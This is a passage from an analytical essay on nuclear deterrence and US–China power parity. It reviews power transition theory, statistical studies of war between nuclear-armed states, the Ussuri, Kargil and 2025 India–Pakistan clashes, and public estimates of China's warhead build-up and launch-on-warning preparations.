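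None of those wars involved two nuclear-armed states, so they cannot show whether nuclear weapons would have prevented them. Kugler and Zagare acknowledge that the post-parity stage had not yet occurred in the nuclear era and that their evidence for it is indirect. They point to the alarm of successive American presidents over supposed gaps in missile strength. This alarm shows that officials thought small margins mattered, but not that they would have gone to war over them.

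More direct evidence comes from states that defied a nuclear power when they had few nuclear weapons or none. If nuclear threats work, they should work best against opponents who cannot respond in kind. Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980), in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, list several failures. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. China attacked American forces in Korea in 1950, when it had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, when its nuclear weapons could reach America's European allies but not the United States. Kugler (1984), in *Terror without Deterrence*, examined extreme crises since 1945 and detected no substantial change in how nuclear and non-nuclear nations dealt with each other. He also found no evidence that nuclear weapons had made relations among the three "nuclear giants" more stable.

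These cases count against the idea that nuclear weapons let their owner get its way. They are weaker evidence about the effects of mutual vulnerability, because Moscow and Beijing may have judged, correctly, that Washington would not use nuclear weapons over Berlin, Korea or Hungary. Kugler and colleagues expected this reply and answered that cases between two nuclear powers are just as hard to interpret. If fear of nuclear war made the Soviet Union retreat over Cuba in 1962, they asked, why did the same fear not stop the United States from pushing so hard?

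They therefore tried a different test, reasoning that if two states deter each other, each must respond when the other strengthens its nuclear forces, even after both can retaliate. They looked for this pattern in American and Soviet spending on offensive strategic weapons between 1952 and 1976. For each country, they estimated how a year's spending depended on its own spending the year before and on its rival's spending. Each extra dollar of Soviet spending was associated with about 35 cents less American spending, whereas in an arms race American spending would have risen. This estimate became statistically reliable only after they removed four unusual years. American spending had no detectable effect on Soviet spending. Allowing two to five years for a response gave even weaker results.

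The share of American military spending that went to offensive strategic weapons also fell, from 17.7 per cent in the late 1950s to 6.8 per cent in the early 1970s, while the Soviet share rose from 6.6 to 12.7 per cent. Kugler and colleagues attributed the spending to pressures inside each country, such as the need to replace old weapons and the influence of officials who wanted more. They concluded that there was no arms race, and so no mutual deterrence.

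The conclusion is much stronger than the data support. The series covers only 25 years and relies on American estimates of what Soviet weapons would have cost to build in the United States. A more basic problem is that the argument assumes deterrence requires an arms race. If Brodie was right that extra warheads add little, a government with a secure force can safely spend less while its rival spends more. American spending might have fallen because Washington thought it already had enough weapons.

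Lieber, Press and Green also reject much of the theory of the nuclear revolution, but for nearly the opposite reason. They argue that the superpowers competed too hard for the theory to be right. The two criticisms are only partly compatible. Annual spending totals could miss the competition in quality that Green describes, because a government can spend less overall and still buy missiles accurate enough to threaten the other side's silos.

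### The missing preventive strikes

The United States had the only nuclear weapons until 1949 and a large advantage for many years afterwards, but it never attacked the Soviet Union to stop it from catching up. Kugler and Zagare think their theory explains this better than classical deterrence theory, because a dominant state content with the existing order has no reason to attack. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) reports that General Douglas MacArthur proposed in 1951 to bomb China and use atomic weapons in the Korean War, and that President Truman immediately refused. Fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation cannot explain the refusal, because China had no nuclear weapons, though Truman may have feared a wider war with the Soviet Union.

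Soviet restraint towards China is harder to explain in this way. In their criticism of the classical theory, Kugler and Zagare argue that the Soviet Union must have been dissatisfied, because otherwise the United States would have had nothing to deter. They also say that it had nuclear preponderance over China in the early years of the Chinese force. By their rules, a dissatisfied state with preponderance imposes its will on its opponent, whatever its attitude to risk, but the Soviet Union did not destroy China's weapons, even after the border clashes of 1969.

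Power transition theorists could reply that Soviet leaders resented the American-led order but not China's position in it, though this is hard to reconcile with the bitterness of the rivalry. Or they could say that Soviet preponderance had already shrunk to superiority, a stage in which a cautious leader holds back. But in that case, a small chance of losing a city or two probably restrained the Soviet leaders, which is very close to what Brodie would have said.

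### Kim and Morrow's objection

*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (Kim and Morrow, 1992) accepts that a shift in power can lead to war but rejects the idea that it produces a major one. In its account of bargaining, a state should press its demands whenever it expects to gain, and a rival that can see the shift coming should concede a little at a time. Grievances would then never build up enough to drive a great war. Equality would also have no special effect, since a rise to 70 or 130 per cent of the rival's power should affect demands in the same way as a rise to 100 per cent.

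Kim and Morrow then worked out when a rising state would rather fight than wait. For typical values of the variables, it becomes more willing to fight as its leaders become more accepting of risk and less satisfied with the status quo, and as the expected cost of war falls. Risk and dissatisfaction are also important in Kugler and Zagare's model, but the two models differ on cost. In Kim and Morrow's model, a higher expected cost makes war less likely even if the balance of power keeps shifting, so they concluded that governments that foresaw a long and bloody war would not start it.

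Great wars have still happened, and Kim and Morrow explain them as small wars that grew. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, the First World War with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. Other powers joined because of alliances and linked disputes, and the wars became longer and bloodier than the governments that started them had expected.

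If the prospect of nuclear retaliation raises the expected cost of war between great powers, Kim and Morrow's result implies that such a war becomes less likely. Kugler and Zagare conclude the opposite, although both models treat leaders as rational. But this deterrent effect depends on what kind of war leaders expect. A Chinese government that expected to take Taiwan in a short campaign, before the United States decided whether to intervene, would weigh the cost of a small war. If American and perhaps Japanese forces then joined, China would be fighting a much larger war that its government might never have chosen.

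Their bargaining argument also looks weaker for Taiwan than for most disputes. Sovereignty over an island is hard to transfer gradually, and Washington might refuse an early concession for fear of strengthening Beijing's next demand.

### China and the meaning of dissatisfaction

Later statements of the theory keep its account of growth but put more weight on satisfaction. In *Power Transition Theory*, Tammen, Kugler and Lemke treat each nation's view of the status quo as one way their approach differs from realism. Researchers in this tradition often say a challenger has reached parity when it has 80 per cent of the dominant state's capabilities. China has probably met that standard if its economy is adjusted for price differences between the two countries, so whether it is satisfied with the existing order becomes the more important question.

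Power transition theorists argue that parity can pass peacefully when the rising state is satisfied with the existing order. The United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century without a war, and they attribute this largely to American contentment with the order that Britain had led. But this explanation is useful only if researchers can measure dissatisfaction before a war starts, since inferring it from the attack would be circular. China is a difficult case because its attitude varies by issue. It grew rich by trading within the existing order and has good reason to keep much of it, yet it rejects the present status of Taiwan. It could be fairly content with the international order as a whole and still fight over Taiwan.

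The political scientist Steve Chan notes that recent warnings about a war between the United States and a rising China have predecessors in power transition theory. These warnings often invoke Thucydides, who wrote that the growth of Athenian power frightened the Spartans and forced them to go to war. In his account the established power was dissatisfied with how things were going, whereas Organski expected the challenger to start the war. *Preventive or Revisionist Challenge During Power Transition?* applies Thucydides' account to the present and argues that the United States began a preventive strategic competition to halt and reverse China's rise. Strategic competition is far from preventive war, but if the argument is right, the theory's most reassuring assumption, that the dominant state is content, no longer holds.

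Kugler and Zagare thought the dominant state was unlikely to be dissatisfied, but they worked out what would happen if it were. The stage before parity would no longer be reliably safe. The stronger state would hold back only if its leaders were averse to risk. Otherwise it would press its demands, and the weaker state would either give in or, if its own leaders were willing to take risks, fight.

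Power transition theory offers mixed support for keeping an American lead in AI. If AI raises productivity, a lead could slow or reverse the shift in national power and postpone parity. But Kugler and Zagare opposed attempts to regain superiority, because failed attempts reduce the rivals' trust in each other and their commitment to the status quo. An American effort to hold China back in AI could therefore delay the transition but leave China more dissatisfied when it came.

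## What the record of nuclear-armed rivals since 1945 shows

No two nuclear-armed great powers have fought a major war with each other since 1945, but much else has changed in that time. Political scientists have tried to isolate the weapons' effect by comparing pairs of states that have them with pairs that do not.

### Counting wars between pairs of states

Statistical studies of nuclear weapons and war usually treat each pair of states in each year as one observation. They record whether the two fought, then use regression to estimate how the odds of fighting change when one or both have nuclear weapons. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that the odds of war fell steeply when both states had them. When only one did, which he called asymmetry, war and lesser military disputes both became more likely. His result therefore does not directly show whether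 unequal arsenals are dangerous when both states have nuclear weapons.

Rauchhaus's estimate implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reran his analysis with his data and code and traced the size of the figure to a computational error. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they used methods they thought more suitable and found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less likely to clash at low levels.

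Estimates in the millions often result from having almost no wars to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary rivals fought 10 wars in 1,000 pair-years (a pair-year is one pair observed for one year) and nuclear-armed rivals fought none in 300. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates the effect of nuclear weapons as the one that makes these data most probable. A tenfold cut in the odds of war fits better than a twofold cut, and a larger cut always fits better than a smaller one. The best-fitting effect is therefore infinite, so the software stops at an arbitrary point and reports an enormous number.

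Even a record of no wars in those 300 pair-years would be weaker evidence than it looks, because there would be about a 5 per cent chance of such a record if nuclear weapons made no difference. If the nuclear-armed rivals had fought one war in that time, the estimated reduction in the odds of war would fall from infinite to about threefold. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether borderline cases count as wars. Researchers commonly call a conflict a war once it has killed 1,000 people in battle, and the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 was close to that threshold.

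With so few wars, a test can also miss a large effect, so Bell and Miller's result does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect. They accept that the weapons may deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest. They mainly argue that nuclear-armed states have other reasons not to fight each other. Conventional war between great powers is very destructive, and most nuclear-armed states are far apart. They did find more low-level conflict when only one of two states had nuclear weapons, which they attributed to new nuclear powers taking on wider interests and quarrelling with new opponents. They found little evidence that these states relied on nuclear weapons to protect them while they attacked stronger states.

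Suh (2023) challenged that finding in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*. Bell and Miller had included every pair of states, although most pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have nothing to fight about. They had also pooled all the pairs in one regression, which can mistake lasting differences between pairs for effects of the bomb. When Suh handled these differences in other ways, the evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive became much weaker. Suh still found that other states were less likely to target nuclear-armed states in military disputes. This is evidence of deterrence, but it covers disputes of all sizes and attackers with or without nuclear weapons, so it doesn't restore Rauchhaus's finding about war between two nuclear powers.

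The results also depend on what counts as conflict. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagree because they overlooked indirect conflict, and finds that two nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. If this is right, some rivals recorded as at peace in the earlier data were fighting indirectly instead.

### Ussuri, Kargil and May 2025

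War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* counted only two cases of fighting between the forces of two nuclear-armed states: the Soviet–Chinese border conflict of 1969 and Kargil. A fuller list today would add Soviet pilots' secret combat against Americans in the Korean War, an air skirmish between India and Pakistan in 2019, a brawl in 2020 in which Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other with clubs and stones, and four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

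In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 men. The Soviet Union had around 10,000 nuclear warheads, and China had at most a few dozen, with little means of delivering them to Moscow. The Soviets were far better equipped, though China had many more people. A second battle on the island involved tanks and rocket artillery. More fighting followed in Xinjiang in August, and Soviet officials hinted that they might bomb China's nuclear sites. The crisis eased in September, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport and they agreed to negotiate.

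The Soviet Union gained rather little from its superiority. Moscow got the border talks it had demanded, but China did not give up the island. Fear of China's few nuclear weapons may have restrained Soviet leaders, but so may fear of a huge conventional war. The political scientist John Mueller cites the Soviet historian Roy Medvedev on Soviet fears of fighting a "poorly armed but extremely populous and fanatical China".

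At Kargil, too, the weaker side moved first. In the winter of 1998–99, months after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India had the larger economy and army, but estimates of the two nuclear arsenals overlap, so it is uncertain which country had more usable weapons. India responded with infantry, artillery and air strikes but ordered its aircraft not to cross the line. It lost more than 500 soldiers. By July it had retaken much of the ground, and Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed under pressure from President Clinton to withdraw the remaining troops.

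Gerchicoff argues that nuclear deterrence best explains why the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan did not become a full-scale war. A comparison with 1965 supports this view. When Pakistan sent fighters into Kashmir that year, India eventually attacked across the international border towards Lahore. It did not do so in 1999, although this time it was already winning back the ground, and its restraint brought it diplomatic support that it would have lost by invading.

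The fighting of May 2025 went deeper into Pakistan. After gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-held Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called terrorist camps, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan said it shot down several Indian aircraft, and India later admitted some losses. The two sides exchanged drones and missiles, and on 10 May India hit Pakistani air bases, including one near army headquarters in Rawalpindi. India's economy was about ten times the size of Pakistan's, but each country had about 170 or 180 nuclear warheads.

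The fighting stopped that afternoon. President Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire, while India said that the two armies had arranged it directly. Pakistani officials had said that the prime minister was calling a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that it had met. The announcement may have been meant as a warning, but there is little public evidence of how much it influenced India. Neither side had sent ground forces across the border, and both could claim to have hit the other hard, which made it easier to stop.

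In all three conflicts, one side clearly had more overall power. The nuclear balance varied much more, from overwhelming Soviet superiority in 1969 to near-equality in 2025, yet every conflict stayed limited. Unequal power did not prevent small attacks, and at Ussuri and Kargil the weaker state started the fighting. Power transition theorists can fairly reply that their theory is about major wars.

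### Whether the larger arsenal wins a crisis

Crises are more common than clashes, so researchers have used them to test whether nuclear superiority helps a state short of war. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, described a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. The state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less if the crisis escalates, so it can accept more risk, and its opponent is more likely to give way. He studied 26 confrontations between pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1946 to 2001 and found that the state with more warheads won more often. The result held after he controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and second-strike capability.

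*Survivability not Superiority*, a 2013 draft paper by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, found that Kroenig's data could not support so firm a conclusion. The dataset lists each confrontation twice, once from each side, so its 52 observations contain much less independent information than 52 separate crises would. Kroenig had tried to correct for this, but an error in the data grouped the observations wrongly. Fixing the error made the uncertainty around his estimate about 43 per cent larger than reported. With a further correction for small samples, the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if superiority had no effect rose from 0.3 to 7 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

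They also disputed how Kroenig recorded several crises. He counted Ussuri as a Soviet victory based on Henry Kissinger's memoirs, whereas they followed most historians in calling it a stalemate. He counted the 1995 Taiwan Strait crisis as an American victory because China did not invade. They called it a draw because there was no good evidence that China had meant to invade, and its military exercises had arguably discouraged Taiwan from declaring independence. They proposed seven such changes and ran simulations in which each change had a set probability of being correct. A probability of about 5 per cent was enough to make Kroenig's result statistically insignificant, even by a looser 10 per cent standard.

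The most important problem for the question of parity is that, in almost every case, the state with more nuclear weapons was also stronger conventionally. The exceptions were the crises over Angola and Afghanistan in the 1970s, both between the superpowers. With so few exceptions, a regression can't reliably show which advantage mattered.

Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning and having an assured second strike, which fits Brodie's view that survival matters more than numbers. They warned that the data were too thin for firm conclusions, and the estimated effects on a state's chance of winning ranged from almost nothing to more than 80 per cent.

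In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) asked whether nuclear weapons help a state force concessions. They considered the standard crisis dataset unsuitable because roughly 85 per cent of its crises contain no coercive threat. For example, it lists the Congo hostage crisis of 1964 as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although neither had threatened the other. They instead used a dataset of 210 demands that states made between 1918 and 2001 and backed with a threat of force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

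Nuclear-armed challengers won concessions 20 per cent of the time, or 16 per cent when the target had no nuclear weapons, compared with 32 per cent for other challengers. After allowing for the stakes, conventional power and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. Larger arsenals did not help either. They argued that this is because nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory or freeing hostages, and because the harm to the challenger from using them would usually outweigh the value of the concession.

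Kroenig criticized the dataset in an online exchange in 2013, when Sechser and Fuhrmann published an earlier version of the study. He pointed out that in some of their models, states with weaker conventional forces were more successful at coercion. He thought this was so implausible that the data had to be biased towards weak states.

But weak states may succeed more often because they make threats only when they expect them to work. Strong states may get many concessions without threatening anyone, which leaves only stubborn opponents in the data. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for such selection effects. They found that nuclear-armed challengers made fewer demands over territory or leadership than other challengers, and their results barely changed when they modeled both the decision to threaten and the outcome.

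In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) think both camps still neglect the problem. If leaders take the nuclear balance into account before they enter a crisis, it may have little visible effect on how the crisis ends. In a 2024 draft, they found that about 30 per cent of attempts at nuclear coercion succeeded. They expected a large nuclear advantage to help mainly when leaders had not taken it into account beforehand.

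Crises may also work in different ways, as *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues, in which case an average over all of them would depend on which cases were selected. Policy writers still draw firm conclusions. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that supporters of superiority confuse deterring an attack with forcing a concession, and that President Kennedy saw no value in superiority at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis data are too weak to settle whether superiority helps, but they give little reason to expect that extra warheads alone would let a state get its way.

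### Mueller's case that nuclear weapons did not keep the peace

Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have avoided war with each other even without nuclear weapons. Their leaders remembered the Second World War, which had killed about 50 million people. Both countries had come out of it dominant in their own regions and had little reason to risk those gains. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct war with the West. The Korean War also showed both sides how easily a limited attack could grow into a larger war.

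Even if the Soviet Union could have overrun Western Europe, it would still have faced American industry. During the Second World War, the United States had supplied the Soviets with more than 400,000 trucks and nearly 2,000 locomotives while fighting Germany and Japan. Mueller thought Stalin understood that he could not stop the American economy from mobilising against him. A nuclear war would be worse than another world war, but Mueller compared the difference to that between jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and a fifth-floor one, both of which anyone reasonably content with life would avoid.

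In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, his reply to Mueller, Jervis argued, much as Brodie had, that a nuclear war would devastate the winner too, whereas the United States had emerged from the Second World War richer and stronger than before. A leader who hopes for that outcome may gamble on a conventional war, as the leaders of Germany and Japan did. Mueller conceded that nuclear weapons might prevent escalation if a reckless leader took power, or if a state feared that it was about to lose an arms race catastrophically. He called this extra insurance against very unlikely events.

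Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons. But Mueller's explanation is less reassuring when applied to the United States and China. China is not content with Taiwan's status, and few people alive remember the Second World War. Mueller considered American industry the main conventional deterrent, but China's factories now produce considerably more than America's. If he is right about the Cold War, some of what kept the peace then is missing now, and nuclear deterrence, which he thought unnecessary, may matter more.

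### What so few cases can establish about parity

The fighting on the Ussuri, at Kargil and in May 2025 is enough to disprove the claim that nuclear-armed states never fight each other directly. Estimating how much nuclear weapons reduce the risk of major war is much harder. The United States and Russia (or the Soviet Union before it) have both had nuclear weapons since 1949, and China has had them alongside each since 1964. That makes about 200 pair-years without a major war. If each pair had faced a steady risk of 1.5 per cent a year, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance that no major war occurred in that time. Over 40 years, that annual risk adds up to about 45 per cent for a single pair.

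Since 1945, nuclear-armed rivals have been at peace more often than they have been at power parity. The United States and the Soviet Union reached rough nuclear parity in the 1970s. Their worst crises, over Berlin and Cuba, came earlier, when the United States was far ahead. This counts against the idea that nuclear parity is especially dangerous, though Soviet forces had also become harder to destroy by the 1970s. But the two countries never reached power parity, because the Soviet economy was never much more than about half the size of the American one, well short of the 80 per cent threshold.

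China overtook Russia by a wide margin and without a war while both had nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence may have helped, but the two governments had mended relations by 1989 and later settled their border, so a power transition theorist could attribute the peace to satisfaction instead. The United States and China are the only hostile pair of nuclear-armed great powers to have reached parity on this measure, which they did in the early 2010s if China's output is adjusted for prices.

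## China's nuclear expansion and what numerical parity would change

By the early 2010s, China's economy was nearly as large as America's after adjusting for price differences, but its nuclear arsenal was still small. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) estimates that China had about 290 warheads as late as 2019 and has about 620 today. American officials now warn that China could have as many nuclear weapons as the United States within a few years. Public estimates give little support to that timeline, and under most theories of nuclear deterrence, equal numbers have no special importance.

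### How outsiders count Chinese warheads

China has never published the size of its arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues, who track nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit, published the estimate of 620 warheads in July 2026. They look for missile bases in commercial satellite images, count the launchers or the garages built for them, and assign each type of missile a likely number of warheads. They check the result against parades, Chinese military texts, American statements and private conversations with officials.

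Most of the warheads that Kristensen and colleagues count are for intercontinental missiles. China has about 475 launchers for these, and they think over 300 may have missiles, carrying over 400 warheads in total. They assign perhaps 100 more to the DF-26 missile, which can reach Guam but not the American mainland, and up to 20 to bombers. Most of the rest are for missile submarines.

The biggest recent change is in the northern deserts, where China has been building 320 missile silos since 2020: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is adding 30 more, for an older type of missile, in mountains further south and east. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of the desert silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, though they accept it could have happened unobserved.

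This disagreement affects the total. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024. Kristensen and colleagues at FAS reach a figure above 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and without those their count would be nearer 460. They assume that China has already made warheads for missiles it is still installing. The two estimates agree partly because Kristensen and colleagues adjusted their count to accommodate the Pentagon's number, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The Pentagon has intelligence that outsiders lack, but it rarely publishes its evidence.

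The American numbers are more certain. According to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, the last official count, which the government declassified in 2024, was 3,748 warheads in September 2023. The FAS estimate is close to that, at about 3,700. China is further behind in deployed warheads, those on missiles or at bomber bases. SIPRI estimates that it has only about 34.

China's six missile submarines add less to its ability to retaliate than their number suggests. They have 12 launch tubes each and are usually based on Hainan island in the South China Sea. Even their newer missile, the JL-3, cannot reach the continental United States from those waters. To threaten the north-west of the country, they would probably have to sail to the Bohai Sea, and to threaten Washington, DC, they would have to sail past north-east Japan. The first boats of the class were also about a hundred times louder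 than the quietest American or Russian ones. The Pentagon describes their patrols as "near-continuous", but on 8 March 2026 satellite images showed four of the six at their base and the other two at a shipyard.

### Testing the forecast of 1,000 warheads by 2030

In December 2025 the Pentagon repeated its forecast that China would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China had 620 at the beginning of 2026, so to reach 1,000 it would have to add 95 a year until the start of 2030, or 76 a year until the end of 2030. SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 in 2025. The Pentagon reported "a slower rate of production" in 2024 but did not explain it.

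The table shows where different constant rates would lead if the American stockpile stayed at 3,700.

| Warheads added per year | Where the rate comes from | Chinese stockpile at the end of 2030 | Equality with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | SIPRI's estimate for 2025 | 720 | 2180 |
| 76 | Slowest rate that reaches 1,000 by the end of 2030 | 1,000 | 2066 |
| 100 | Approximate pace from 2020 to 2024, on Pentagon figures | 1,120 | 2056 |
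| 616 | Rate needed for equality in five years | 3,700 | End of 2030 |

Nobody outside government can measure a yearly change of 20 warheads with much confidence if they don't know whether the 160 warheads in the silo fields exist. The Pentagon's forecast is also open to doubt, since Kristensen and colleagues think it simply extends the growth from 2019 to 2023 out to 2030. Continuing that growth to 2035 gives about 1,500 warheads, a number the Pentagon published in 2022 but has left out of every annual report since.

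Schneider, a former Pentagon official now at the National Institute for Public Policy, doesn't believe the slowdown happened. He argues that a country would not cut warhead production while it was adding launchers and renovating its warhead factories. He points out that the FAS team counted only 30 armed silos in early 2025, while the Pentagon counted more than 100 at the end of that year. He asks how production could have slowed if China had armed 70 more. He suspects Chinese disinformation, biased analysis inside the American government, or both.

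His comparison mixes two organisations' estimates, so the difference of 70 may come from their methods rather than from new missiles. China could also have filled the silos with warheads it had made earlier, as Kristensen and colleagues assume. The work at the factories is better evidence for his argument, but it shows that China wants to be able to make more warheads later, which is compatible with slow production now.

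The supply of fissile material may also limit China's arsenal. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated in 2023 that China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think this could be enough for roughly 1,000 warheads by 2030, but not for another thousand by 2035. China stopped making plutonium for weapons decades ago. It is now building two fast-breeder reactors, which it describes as civilian and which by some estimates could yield over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. If 2.9 tonnes is enough for 1,000 warheads, that would be enough for about 110 more each year. However, other countries have had serious trouble running such reactors, and at the start of 2026 it was unclear whether the first of China's two was supplying electricity.

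Others think China has more room to expand its arsenal. Schneider cites estimates that its existing fissile material is enough for anywhere from 860 to nearly 3,900 warheads, and Zhang considers fissile material a weaker constraint than people often assume. The supply of material probably matters little for the 2030 forecast but a good deal for an arsenal approaching the American total.

American forecasts of the Chinese arsenal have been wrong in both directions. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s. The Pentagon then predicted that the stockpile would double over the next decade, and two years later it reported that China had already passed 400. These errors therefore do not show whether the present forecast is more likely to be too high or too low.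 China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but production would have to return fairly soon to near its pace of the early 2020s.

### Preparing to launch on warning

A missile in a silo cannot move, so an enemy knows where to aim. One remedy is to build so many silos that the attacker uses up its warheads on them. Another is launch on warning, firing missiles when sensors detect an incoming attack but before any warhead has landed. The Pentagon believes China is preparing to do this, which the Chinese military calls "early warning counterstrike".

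The evidence on whether China would launch on warning is mostly about equipment and training. Solid-fuelled missiles like those meant for the desert silos can launch quickly. By early 2025 China probably had five early-warning satellites. The Pentagon disclosed that in December 2024 China test-launched several intercontinental missiles from silos in quick succession (Liang 2026, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*). In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered a launch on the spot instead of trying to escape. Kristensen and colleagues note that this unit may have had conventional missiles. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government said it was improving early warning and rapid response, but did not say that it would launch on warning.

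China's habit of storing warheads away from its missiles makes launch on warning hard to carry out in peacetime. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to cross the Pacific, and no crew could fetch a warhead from a mountain depot and fit it in that time. Xi Jinping has also removed several leaders of the missile force in a corruption purge, and Kristensen and colleagues doubt that he would give it warheads in normal times. But China is building underground facilities at some of its silo fields, and these might store warheads close to the missiles. Most of the missiles would probably get their warheads in a crisis, when Chinese leaders feared an attack, and could launch on warning from then on.

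A policy of launching on warning would not break China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, because the enemy would already have fired. It would make a disarming strike much harder, since China's silos might be empty when the warheads arrived. But it would also give Chinese leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning was real, during a crisis, when a mistake would be most likely. The United States and Russia have accepted that risk for decades, and both say that being able to launch before an attack lands is stabilising.

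### Parity or survival

Senior American officials mostly describe China's build-up as a race to catch up. Schneider quotes Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, who told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that China might reach parity "within the next four or five years". To match the whole American stockpile in five years, China would have to add 616 warheads a year, about six times its pace in the early 2020s. To match the roughly 1,700 deployed American warheads, it would have to add about 216 a year and put all its warheads on launchers. President Trump said in November 2026 that China could catch up within the next decade, according to Qatar Day (2026).

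Some American commanders have objected to comparing total numbers of weapons. Thomas Bussiere, then deputy commander of US Strategic Command, said in 2021 that what mattered was the weapons in the field and their readiness. That is a reasonable way to judge military strength, but China is even further behind by that measure.

Zhang uses Chinese-language sources to argue that the purpose of the expansion is survival. On his account, Chinese leaders have always built their nuclear force against whichever country they considered the main adversary. From 1969 that was the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, once they judged that they could strike back at Soviet cities, they stopped enlarging the force and producing fissile material, although the superpowers each had tens of thousands of warheads. China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, but the two countries were then close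 to being allies.

Zhang continues that after 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary. Its existing force no longer met its earlier standard, because American missiles might destroy most of it on the ground and American defences might intercept the rest. Chinese leaders decided the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. Zhang expects its eventual size to depend heavily on what the United States builds. *Raising the Minimum* (Goldstein 2022) also attributes the build-up partly to American missile defence and nuclear doctrine, and denies that China was seeking numerical superiority.

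China's decision to stop expanding its arsenal in the 1980s is hard to explain if its leaders valued equal numbers for their own sake. But Xi may want more than those earlier leaders did. In 2024, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether China still held to the limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States. Kristensen and colleagues list survival, national prestige and the wish for a world-class military among the likely reasons for the silos.

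A survivable nuclear force may also help China to attack. In *La corsa della Cina alle armi nucleari e il ruolo dell'IA*, the Italian news agency AGI (2026) describes Chinese military writings about a "nuclear shield" for a war over Taiwan. The shield was originally meant to stop Washington from using nuclear weapons against the invasion fleet or Chinese cities. In more recent writings, it is also meant to discourage the United States from intervening with conventional forces. The same writers worry that American AI could weaken the shield. Even if Beijing wants only secure retaliation, it could therefore become more willing to use force, because its own vulnerability had been one reason for caution.

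China's apparent interest in smaller warheads fits the survival account less well. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing weapons with a yield below 10 kilotons, less than that of the Hiroshima bomb, for strikes on military targets. A country that wanted only to threaten retaliation against cities would have little use for them. China's interest in them suggests some planning for limited nuclear war, as Lieber and Press would expect.

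How far China expands beyond filling its new desert silos would partly test Zhang's explanation that the build-up is about survival. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that if China put a single-warhead missile in every new silo, its intercontinental force would grow from just over 400 warheads to about 600. With its other weapons unchanged, the total stockpile would be a little over 800. If China stopped near that number, Zhang's explanation would look strong. A stockpile far beyond 1,000 would require multiple warheads on many missiles or a much larger submarine fleet, and survival would be a less convincing explanation unless American defences had also grown greatly. On the evidence so far, survival is the better explanation of why the build-up began, but it is much less certain that survival explains where Chinese leaders intend to stop.

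### What equal numbers would add

Suppose each Chinese warhead had a 1 per cent chance of surviving an American first strike, getting through missile defences and reaching its target, independently of the others. From an arsenal of 620, about six would arrive on average, with about a 0.2 per cent chance that none did. From an arsenal of 3,700, about 37 would arrive. The larger attack would be far worse, but Brodie and Waltz would say that an American president who expected to lose six cities was already deterred, so China's next 3,000 warheads would add almost nothing to deterrence.

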